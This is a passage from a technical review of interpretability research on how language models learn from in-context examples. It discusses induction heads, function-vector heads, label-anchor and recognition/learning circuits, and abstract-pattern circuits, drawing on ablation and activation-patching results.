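Copying might nevertheless be a necessary stage in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one model, they ignored prediction errors wherever the correct token completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, including most of what rewards copying. The resulting model had one head with an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and was 66% less accurate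 at repeating random sequences. Ignoring errors at an equal number of random positions had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 training steps.

The researchers then gave both models five examples of each of 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying it.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with less copying |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
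| All tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Knowledge tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 12.4% | 21.4% |

The second row is needed because some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When it did not appear, the ordinary model did worse, perhaps because its copying heads always promoted wrong answers. A model can therefore learn to answer from stored knowledge without the sudden appearance of many induction heads. But both models were small and inaccurate, and some weak induction heads remained, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn this without any induction heads.

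It also changes how to interpret the jump in training that Olsson and colleagues observed. When Şahin and colleagues compared the 50th and 500th tokens only where copying could not supply the answer, the ordinary model improved without a sudden jump, so the original measure had mostly tracked copying. *Beyond Induction Heads* by Minegishi and colleagues (2025) suggests that other abilities develop more gradually. When small models had to infer a task from examples, they went through several phases of training, each with its own circuit.

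### Can copying explain a map?

It can be hard to tell copying from something more elaborate, as a dispute over one experiment shows. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk across it, so that each word was next to the previous one on the grid, as in "apple bird milk sand". They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the sequence of words, not the grid. After enough words, the model assigned most of its probability for the next word to the last word's neighbours on the grid.

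The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The words formed a grid like the hidden one. To measure the match, they added up the squared distances between neighbours' vectors:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

*A* is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 for all others, and *h* is a word's average activation. This quantity reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose sharply, so Park and colleagues suggested that the model first reorganises its representations to match the grid and then uses them to choose the next word. The model's accuracy did not follow the curve they calculated for a model that only repeats neighbours it has seen. But their calculation assumed perfect recall after one or two sightings, and a copying circuit that becomes more reliable with repetition would follow a different curve.

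Andy Arditi argued for the simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so copying that word always gives a valid next word. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered the model's probability on valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

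The grid survived the removal of induction heads but not of previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that a previous-token head mixes some of the preceding word into each word, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. He gave 16 words random vectors *e* and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, where *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of word *i*:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

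One such step was enough to produce a grid in the plot. The map could therefore be a by-product of copying. Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) replied that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and found both shapes in separate sets of directions in the activations. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions had almost no effect. Copying the final activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt.

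That last result does not rule out copying, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt that supplied the activation. The fit between activations and the ring also got worse as the prompt got longer, with the measure rising from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better). The steering experiment is stronger evidence that the model carries some general information about which graph it is in. But the model may make little use of such maps. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could use them after an intervening instruction and, according to Arditi's summary, found that the representations are largely inert.

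Even if induction explains this game completely, it works there because the prompt contains every answer.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, the average indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by one score included none of the top 2% by the other. In the rest, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the top heads by one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by the other.

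This correlation can confound an ablation experiment, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads with high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

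Researchers select function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, so a comparison based on those answers could favor them. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by selecting heads on some tasks and testing them on others. They also repeated the experiment with the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues were right about their own measure, but it captures a different ability from answering from examples.

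In the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, or that these heads do both jobs and their attention becomes more varied.

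The experiment by Şahin and colleagues is evidence against a strong form of the stepping-stone idea, in which a function-vector head must start as an induction head. Function-vector heads still developed in their model, which did little copying, and remained important for its answers. In ordinary training, a head may go through an induction stage because copying is useful at that point, even if it doesn't need to.

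### Heads for the label set and heads for the right label

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. They worked from each head's output at the last token. The final matrix of the model contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a head raises a token's score when its output points along that token's vector. The vectors for the labels, such as "positive" and "negative", span a small subspace. Each head gets two scores:

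$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the head's output, *P* projects it onto the label subspace, *u* is a label's vector, *y* is the correct label and *y*′ is any other. The recognition score is the size of the output within the label subspace. The learning score is how far that part of the output favours the correct label over the others. Suppose that the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive":

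| Head's output | Change to "positive" | Change to "negative" | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | +3 | +3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.2, 2) | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The first head makes the model much more likely to answer with one of the two labels but does not help it choose between them. The second head's output in the subspace is small but points towards the right label.

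Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama 3 8B and tested it on seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy dropped sharply too. Without the learning heads, the model still usually answered with a valid label but often chose the wrong one, so that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%.

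When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, so that the model could learn nothing about which text had which label, removing the learning heads hardly mattered. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the recognition heads they had found with the original labels mattered much less.

They also summed the outputs of each group of heads and added the sum to prompts without examples. In classification, recognition heads restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, and learning heads helped less. In writing a positive or negative film review, learning heads helped more, as rated by another language model. A review has no fixed set of labels, so limiting the possible answers helps little.

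Induction heads mostly served recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% of heads for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning, and removing them caused much the same failures as removing recognition heads. This makes sense because induction heads copy labels from the examples, and they promote all of those labels unless they can distinguish which example fits the query.

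"Recognition" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate over whether examples locate a stored skill. A recognition head finds the set of possible labels, which the prompt contains. "Learning" is ambiguous too, because it can include the use of knowledge from pretraining. The learning heads attended mainly to the query rather than the examples, and a head that learned to tell good reviews from bad ones in pretraining would score highly. In the Parthenon prompt, a component that favours Greece over Italy would count as learning, although the fact is already in the weights.

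Yang and colleagues' results on induction heads seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but the experiments differ. Yang and colleagues did not spare heads that also scored highly in another role, and the right answer in their tasks was one of a few labels, usually visible in the prompt. Heads that copy from the prompt should matter more in such tasks than in ones like naming capitals. Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but that paper found little overlap among the top heads and only a correlation between the scores.

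### Label tokens as collection points

The label of an example is the first place where a model can combine the example's text with its answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that early layers collect information about each example at its label and that later layers read it from there. They tested this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets. Preventing the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words, had little effect. In later layers, the last token's attention to each label also predicted the answer well.

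*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Its prompts had a colon before each label, as in "Label: positive".

1. **Summarise.** The model gathers the meaning of each text at the colon that follows it.
2. **Merge.** Attention heads copy this summary from the colon to the label, which then represents both the text and its label.
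3. **Retrieve.** At the last colon, other heads look for labels whose texts resemble the query and copy them.

The colons held better summaries of the texts than the labels did, which refines the earlier account. The merging heads copied the summary whether or not the label was correct. In the retrieval step, more than half of the heads that read labels showed no clear preference for correct labels. The mechanism is essentially an induction circuit that compares whole texts instead of single tokens. Gao and Gao later traced this kind of lookup in more detail.

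Cho and colleagues tested the steps by cutting each connection in every layer of Llama 3 8B, which was 68.55% accurate with four examples.

| Connection removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Example texts to their colons | −30.60 |
| Query text to the last colon | −28.38 |
| Example colons to their labels | −3.42 |
| Labels to the last colon | −10.22 |
| All examples (zero-shot) | −17.90 |

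Removing equal numbers of random connections did little harm. But cutting the link from the labels to the last colon did not reduce accuracy to the zero-shot level, as it should have if the labels were the only route from the examples to the answer. Preventing the merge had only a small effect, which is a greater problem for the theory. Cho and colleagues conclude that their circuit dominates but that others also operate. At least in this model, the evidence for the summaries is much stronger than the evidence for the merge.

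### Task type and particular pairs

In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) separates the type of task (the schema), such as "a person and their sport", from particular pairs (bindings), such as "Tim" and "basketball". When Kim copied the output of a late MLP from a prompt about people's favourite foods into one about their sports, the model's probabilities moved towards foods in every trial. To test bindings, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the last token from a prompt where Tim plays basketball into one where Tim plays tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

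The two success rates do not support Kim's claim of a double dissociation, in which each intervention would affect one ability and leave the other alone. A shift towards foods is easier to produce than one exact answer, and the residual stream also contains the MLP outputs from that and earlier layers. Late in the network, an MLP output may contain much of the answer as well as the type of task. Kim also gives opposite figures in different passages for whether bindings work better when the model has strong prior knowledge, so that part of the theory is unsupported.

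In Kim's test with 24 samples, 8 of the model's 11 errors were answers copied from another example, and none was the answer it would have given without examples. This would be expected if the model identifies the right type of answer but copies from the wrong line of the prompt. Kim also found that removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most 4.17%, which would be one answer in 24. A test that small could not detect a modest effect, but the result is consistent with other studies' finding that no single head is indispensable.

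### The same name for different heads

The studies agree most on tasks with a few fixed labels. They find that information about an example gathers at or near its label, and that heads in the middle and later layers carry it to the last token. They also find that identifying the set of possible labels is separate from choosing among them. They agree less on what to call the heads involved.

| Name | How researchers identify the heads |
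|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson, Yin and Steinhardt, Yang) | They attend to the token that followed the current one earlier |
| Induction heads (Cho) | They attend strongly from the last colon to the example labels |
| Function-vector heads | Their average output restores the right answer after the labels have been shuffled |
| Recognition heads | They have a large output in the subspace of the labels |
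| Learning heads | Their output in that subspace favours the right label |

A head could meet Cho and colleagues' definition without being able to copy a random sequence. Recognition and learning scores measure only a head's direct effect on the labels, so they would miss a head that works through later layers, as function-vector heads seem to do for antonyms. This matters most when the answer is not in the prompt. A head that signals "country" at the last comma may have little direct effect on the score of "Greece" but still cause the rest of the network to retrieve it.

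## Two circuits traced from the examples to the answer

Identifying one kind of attention head at a time doesn't show how the heads work together to produce an answer. Two papers from 2026 each trace a task from the examples to the answer. Gao and Gao studied prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". Melissa Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* studied patterns of repeated tokens, building on a circuit that another group had found a year earlier. In both tasks the answer is already in the prompt, so neither circuit has to retrieve a fact from the weights.

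### Labels as a memory

Gao and Gao worked mainly with the base version of Qwen3 4B and repeated many of their tests in SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. One of their prompts labels two sentences about food "foo" and two favourable reviews "bar", and then gives a sentence about a steak. Qwen arrives at "foo" in four steps:

1. At each label, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers attend back to the sentence before it and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream. The vector at "foo" then contains both the label itself and the information that it followed a sentence about food.
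2. At the final arrow, other heads add the class of the steak sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the arrow to the labels with the matching class and copy them to the arrow.
4. The last attention heads and MLPs turn the copied labels into logits.

Gao and Gao describe the labels as a key-value memory. Keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it takes from there. If the description is right, the class of a sentence should reach the readers through the keys at its label, and the identity of the label should reach them through the values. To test this, they used pairs of prompts that were identical token for token except in one respect. They copied keys or values from one prompt into the other and measured the change in the margin, their name for the difference in log-probability between the right label and the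 wrong one. The table gives the results for Qwen in nats.

| Difference between the prompts | Total effect on the margin | Copying only the keys of eight readers | Copying only their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label swap acts through the values, while the sentence swap acts through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers seem to use only the class. Eight readers account for only part of either effect. Copying the values at the labels for every head in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label swap's effect. Copying both keys and values at every layer reproduced all of it, but Gao and Gao point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because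 the prompts differ only at the labels.

The evidence from Llama is weaker. Changing a sentence lowered the model's margin by only 0.23 nats. The effect came from the middle layers, which shows roughly where the model stores and reads the class. But the researchers copied keys and values together, one band of layers at a time, so the result doesn't show that the model does this through the keys.

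In Qwen, two heads accounted for 40% of the effect of changing the query's class. They wrote the class to the arrow in a different form from the one at the labels. Their output had almost nothing in common with the class direction at the labels (cosine similarity 0.07), but it matched what the readers' weights pick up when they form their attention queries. In the other two models, many heads contributed to this step.

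### A signal that the labels repeat

Most text contains no list of examples, and a model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong. Qwen retrieves labels reliably only if some label has already appeared twice. It chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. It could retrieve a label that occurred only once if other labels in the prompt repeated.

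The switch depends on the fact that attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. Many heads attend to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. Suppose that a prompt has *N* labels, of which *n* match the query's class. If a reader gives each matching label a score of *L*, the sink a score of *S* and the other labels a score of zero, then its total attention to the matching labels is

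$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where *r* is the contribution of all the remaining tokens. Take four labels with two matches, and let *L* = 2, *S* = 4 and *r* = 0. The reader then gives the matching labels 21% of its attention and the sink most of the rest. If the sink's score falls by 3.25, the matching labels receive 78%, although nothing about the labels has changed.

Gao and Gao measured a drop of that size in one reader when they added a particular direction to the residual stream at the arrow. They had found the direction by comparing prompts that repeated labels to matched prompts in which every label was different. Across three strong readers, adding it lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

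Part of the signal comes from sixteen heads in early layers that attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Later heads average the result over all the labels and bring it to the arrow. The average value along the direction was about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and about −21 for prompts without them. Removing the sixteen heads lowered the value for prompts with repeated labels to −0.3, so roughly half of the difference must have another source. In a later experiment with new prompts, the same removal lowered the value only to +13 and reduced the margin by 0.28 nats.

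Gao and Gao can explain only part of what the direction does. When they removed the sixteen heads, adding the direction to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin. Keeping it out of the attention queries of the twenty heads that read it most strongly reversed only a quarter to a third of that rise. The switch is weak in Llama, which still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the sixteen heads changed the behaviour as predicted only in Qwen.

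To find out why such a switch would develop, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. No switch formed when looking up a label always gave the right answer. They then made the query's label unpredictable in all prompts that had no repetition, so a lookup never helped in those prompts. A switch formed in all four training runs that learned the task, but adding or removing its direction only partly controlled the answer. In checkpoints of the pretrained model OLMo 2, the abilities appeared in a fixed order. The model first copied repeated labels, then stopped giving labels when none repeated, and finally matched labels by class. The one-billion-parameter version never reached the last stage.

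### Brake heads and the number of readers

The readers attend more to labels near the end of the prompt. A group of 24 brake heads counteracts this by lowering the logit of whichever label came last. Removing them raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, but also left the model biased towards the most recent label. The brake heads therefore make the model less sensitive to order but also much less confident in right answers. Their correction works on average but often fails on individual prompts, since rearranging the examples changed the margin by more than one nat in half of the prompts.

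Removing twenty readers together reduced performance by 0.74 nats, while removing the most important single reader reduced it by 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the limited strength of each head, because no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly. That cannot be the whole reason, because some readers must contribute something that others lack. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty and multiplied the output of the other three by four. This recovered about half of the lost performance when the labels were rare words, but hardly any when they were symbols such as "foo".

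Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had found are enough. At the final arrow, they left 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and the late MLPs unchanged, and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt with the same labels. The margin was higher than in the intact model, whereas keeping a random set of 189 heads instead lost nearly all of it. The labels came from an ordinary run, so this test covers reading the memory but not writing it. An earlier version took the replacement outputs from badly matched prompts, and correcting the error changed some results by up to a nat.

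### When the labels are real words

Labels such as "animal" and "food" add a second influence on the answer, because the model knows what they mean. Gao and Gao gave each prompt twice, once with the labels in their usual sense and once with the two exchanged, as in the flipped-label tests of Wei and colleagues. In both versions they measured the margin in favour of the label that the examples support. With usual labels, the examples and the meaning of the words point the same way, and with flipped labels they conflict. The average and half the difference of the two margins therefore separate the two influences:

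$$R = \frac{M_{\text{usual}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{usual}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

*R* is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and *P* is the part that follows word meaning. In Qwen3 4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so *R* is about 2.9 and *P* about 2.5. The researchers repeated the measurement in four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
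|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the examples (*R*) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Follows word meaning (*P*) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| Summed effect of heads that hold down *P* | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the one from the examples grows faster. In the smallest model they cancel, leaving almost no preference between the labels. The largest model gives the label that the examples support nearly three times the probability of the other label. Models of every size had readers, brakes and a working repeat signal, which suggests that following flipped labels does not require a component that small models lack.

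Gao and Gao attribute part of the result to the brakes, because the values in the last row of the table rise with the flipped-label margin. This correlation is only weak evidence that the brakes are a cause.

The figures add up the effects of removing heads one at a time, and the two larger models had 640 heads to test, compared with 288 in the smaller ones. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing a group of late brake heads raised the margin on flipped prompts by 0.4 nats. If those heads made the models follow the examples, removing them should have lowered the margin.

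The part that follows word meaning lies outside the circuit and depends heavily on MLPs that Gao and Gao did not include. Removing those MLPs caused a drop of 3.8 nats with real words as labels and 1.1 with invented ones. Keeping only the 189 heads and the late MLPs preserved nearly all of *R* in Qwen. The explanation of flipped labels is therefore half complete, because it traces how the examples affect the answer but not how the stored meaning of a word like "food" does.

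Instruction tuning barely changed the balance between *R* and *P*. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, *R* rose to 7.30 nats and *P* to 6.75, so the flipped-label margin was 0.55, slightly above the base model's. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM models less likely to reverse familiar labels, so the effect may differ between model families or kinds of tuning. The heads that Gao and Gao found in the base model still preserved 79% of *R* in the tuned Qwen3 4B.

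### Classes that never became keys

The memory works only for classes that the model already represents. Classes defined by the third letter of a word, by word parity or by digits never became usable keys, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. A linear probe at the arrow could decode topic, language and sentiment, but none of these other classes.

Gao and Gao then wrote the missing class into the labels and the query by hand, and accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71%. An experimenter has to know which labels match the query to do this, so the result shows that the readers can use a key for an unfamiliar class once it exists, but not that the model could have worked out the class itself. Gao and Gao call the link between representation and success correlational. If the link holds generally, examples of this kind cannot teach a model a new way of sorting sentences.

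Several of their predictions failed. The attention formula, fitted to prompts with twelve examples, worked for prompts with fewer labels per class but overestimated attention in prompts with eighteen examples. The median error in Qwen was 0.15, above the limit of 0.07 they had set. Each reader's total attention to matching labels was nearly fixed. For one reader, it was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine, so extra examples mostly spread the same attention over more labels.

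The account describes the parts better than it predicts how their strengths change. The researchers had also expected fine-tuning on long prompts to strengthen the brakes, but the brakes stayed the same and the readers became about three times as important. They expected the brakes' total effect to rise with model size, but it fell from 3.8 nats at 4B to 3.3 at 8B. They expected instruction tuning to strengthen only the influence of word meaning, but it strengthened both.

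### A circuit for abstract patterns

The other circuit handles patterns of three tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, as in "cup tree cup", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second, as in "cup tree tree". A prompt contains some complete patterns and then the first two tokens of a new one. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on associations between them.

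Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the circuit in Llama 3 70B, which was right 95% of the time after two examples. They describe three stages:

- **Abstraction.** At the third token of each example, heads in early layers attend to the earlier copy of that token and register its position. "Cup" at the end of "cup tree cup" becomes an instance of A.
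- **Induction.** At the end of the prompt, heads in the middle layers attend to the third tokens of the examples and predict that an A comes next.
- **Retrieval.** Later heads attend to the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished pattern and copy it.

To separate the role of a token from the token itself, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "cup tree cup, road milk" and "tree cup cup, milk road". The first follows ABA and the second ABB, but both should continue with "road". If a head carries the rule, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply ABB to "road milk" and answer "milk", which is wrong for both prompts. Heads at the first two stages had this effect. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any stage quickly brought the probability of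 the right answer close to zero, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only after nearly all were gone.

The scores of the induction-stage heads correlated strongly with the function-vector scores of Todd and colleagues (0.82) and hardly at all with ordinary induction scores (0.13). At least in this task, a function vector seems to carry a prediction about which role comes next. The abstraction is imperfect, however, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model only approximates symbol processing.

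### How the effects grow with more examples

Wessel followed this circuit from one example to ten in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Gemma was right 17% of the time on ABA after one example and 99% after ten. All three stages were detectable after one example. The effects of individual heads, measured as a shift in the difference between two logits, grew as much as eightfold. The leading induction-stage head in Gemma went from 0.9 to 7.4 on ABB. In Gemma and Llama, mostly the same heads had the largest effects at every number of examples.

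Qwen fits this pattern less well. The effect of its leading induction-stage head rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten. Wessel notes that the effect seems to spread over more heads as examples are added, so the circuit as a whole may still get stronger, even though individual heads do not always strengthen.

Wessel then copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. Copying all three stages into Gemma's one-example prompts raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. The method also worked on prompts with no examples, which are only two tokens long. Abstraction heads have nowhere to act in such a prompt, so Wessel copied only the other two stages. The table shows how often each model then followed ABA.

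| Outputs copied into a prompt with no examples | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Induction stage | 31% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Induction stage, from a prompt with different tokens | 23% | 38.5% | 1% |
| Retrieval stage | 17.5% | 48% | 15.5% |
| Both stages | 56% | 72% | 44% |

Two random tokens do not indicate a rule, so a model that fails to continue them with ABA has made no mistake, even though this lowers its accuracy score. The experiment shows that the copied outputs can make the model follow a rule. When they came from an ABB prompt instead, Gemma followed ABB 73% of the time.

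In most of these tests, the ten-example prompt ended with the same two tokens as the prompt that received the outputs, so the retrieval heads may have carried the answer itself. Wessel takes the low figure for Gemma's retrieval stage as evidence against this, but the figure for Llama is 48%, higher than for its induction stage. The third row is a cleaner test because the answer to the other prompt would not help. Gemma and Llama pass it. Qwen fails on ABA, though the rate at which it followed ABB rose from 2.5% to 26.5% in the same test.

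Wessel also built a function vector for Gemma from the outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts. Injecting it into prompts without examples raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%. When Wessel removed the retrieval heads, accuracy with the vector was only 13%. Removing the induction-stage heads instead lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA and made no difference on ABB. The vector can therefore largely replace the induction stage, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token.

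Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 to reach 86%. At its original size, the vector reached 2%. With ten real examples, Gemma reaches 99% without this scaling, so the examples must provide something that the averaged vector lacks or provides too weakly.

### Selection, gating and amplification

Examples can trigger an answer in at least three senses. They can select which label or rule the model uses, open a gate that lets the model use the prompt at all, and amplify a signal already present. The two circuits provide evidence for all three.

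| Sense | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which answer the model gives | Changing a sentence's class changes which label the readers copy, and outputs from ABA and ABB prompts impose different rules |
| Gating | Whether the model reads the examples | The repeat signal draws attention away from the sink |
| Amplification | How strongly the rule affects the answer | Head effects in Gemma grow up to eightfold |

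In Gao and Gao's circuit, the examples fill a memory. The weights cannot contain the fact that "bar" stands for praise in this prompt, so an example must supply it before it can be amplified. In Wessel's circuit, the weights could already support the rule that the third token repeats the first. She argues that examples are better understood as input to an existing computation than as instructions for building a new one.

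That contrast concerns what the examples supply, because in both cases the machinery, including the readers and brakes, is in the weights before anyone writes a prompt. Amplification alone would not be enough for Wessel's circuit. Its input also has to specify which rule to strengthen, since the same two tokens lead to different answers under ABA and ABB.

A Bayesian account also predicts stronger effects with more examples. A more direct test of amplification would be to build a function vector from one-example prompts and scale it up. If it worked as well as a vector from ten-example prompts, the later examples would mainly be strengthening the signal. If it did worse at every scale, they would also be making the signal more accurate. Wessel built her vectors only from prompts with ten examples.

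The two circuits may share some parts. When the prompt contains one example, Wessel's five leading retrieval heads in Qwen3 4B include three of the five strongest readers that Gao and Gao list for the same model (heads 24.30, 28.0 and 29.11, where the first number is the layer). That overlap is very unlikely to be chance, because the model has more than a thousand heads. The heads must match a sentence's class in one task and a token's role in the other, but both tasks require them to find a position in the prompt and copy its token. These heads may be able to find the position using whatever description the earlier layers provide.

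Both mechanisms copy their answers from the prompt, so they would have to change to complete the list of landmarks. No answer repeats in "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," so if a gate controls contextual recall, it must respond to something more general than repetition, perhaps to both answers being countries.

### Partial circuits for stored facts

Vasudeva et al. and Huang et al. explained how small models, trained or built for the purpose, infer a relation from examples and recall the matching fact. As of December 2026, no one appears to have traced the whole process in a pretrained language model, but two studies cover parts of it.

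*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used prompts that require two facts, like the list that leads from Machu Picchu to Lima. Each example paired a city, university or landmark with its country's capital or telephone code, without naming the country. Gemma 2 27B needed more examples on these prompts than on single-step tasks, but reached high accuracy with twenty.

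The researchers looked for heads that carry the unnamed country. They took a prompt that paired universities with telephone codes and ended with EPFL, which is in Switzerland. They then copied head outputs from the last token of this prompt into another that paired cities with capitals and ended with Birmingham. The model should answer "Bern" if the outputs contained "Switzerland", whereas the Swiss telephone code would be of little help in naming a capital.

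Two neighbouring heads in layer 24 had this effect. In such tests, the capital of the other prompt's country was among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and ranked first more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' outputs were also similar for places in the same country, regardless of the kind of place in the query or the kind of answer the prompt required. A smaller, two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had only a weak form of the mechanism.

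These heads bring a stored fact, the country of a place, to the position where the model has to answer, which is close to what the Parthenon prompt requires. The number of examples also matters. With two examples, the heads' outputs already distinguished countries to some extent, but copying them usually had little influence on the answer. The information was present before the model made much use of it, which resembles the growth in Wessel's circuit.

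In the study, later heads had similar outputs whenever prompts called for the same kind of answer, such as a capital, but how the examples cause this is still unknown. Every geography task also required the country, so the results don't show whether the layer 24 heads supply it only when the examples call for it. Running the same test on prompts about dates, such as the year of construction, would settle this. If the heads still supply the country, then the examples do not select that fact, and later layers must determine whether it is used.

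Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced information forward from the examples to the last token. They studied five tasks in Gemma 2 2B, including countries and their capitals and athletes and their sports. For each task, they cut most of the connections between positions in the prompt and measured how much accuracy remained.

A simple set of connections lets each answer attend to its own input, and the last separator attend to all the answers and the query. These connections preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and on capitalising words. Adding connections from earlier examples to later ones brought every task to at least 90% with ten examples. The added connections mainly carried the type of input or output, such as countries, and did not need to carry particular words.

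The researchers also replaced the information that the last separator received from the examples. Information from other correct pairs for the same task worked equally well. Mismatched pairs such as "France, London" caused failures in four tasks, but the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy in the task about athletes. The types of words alone were apparently enough to identify that task, which would explain why random labels do little harm in some tasks but more in others.

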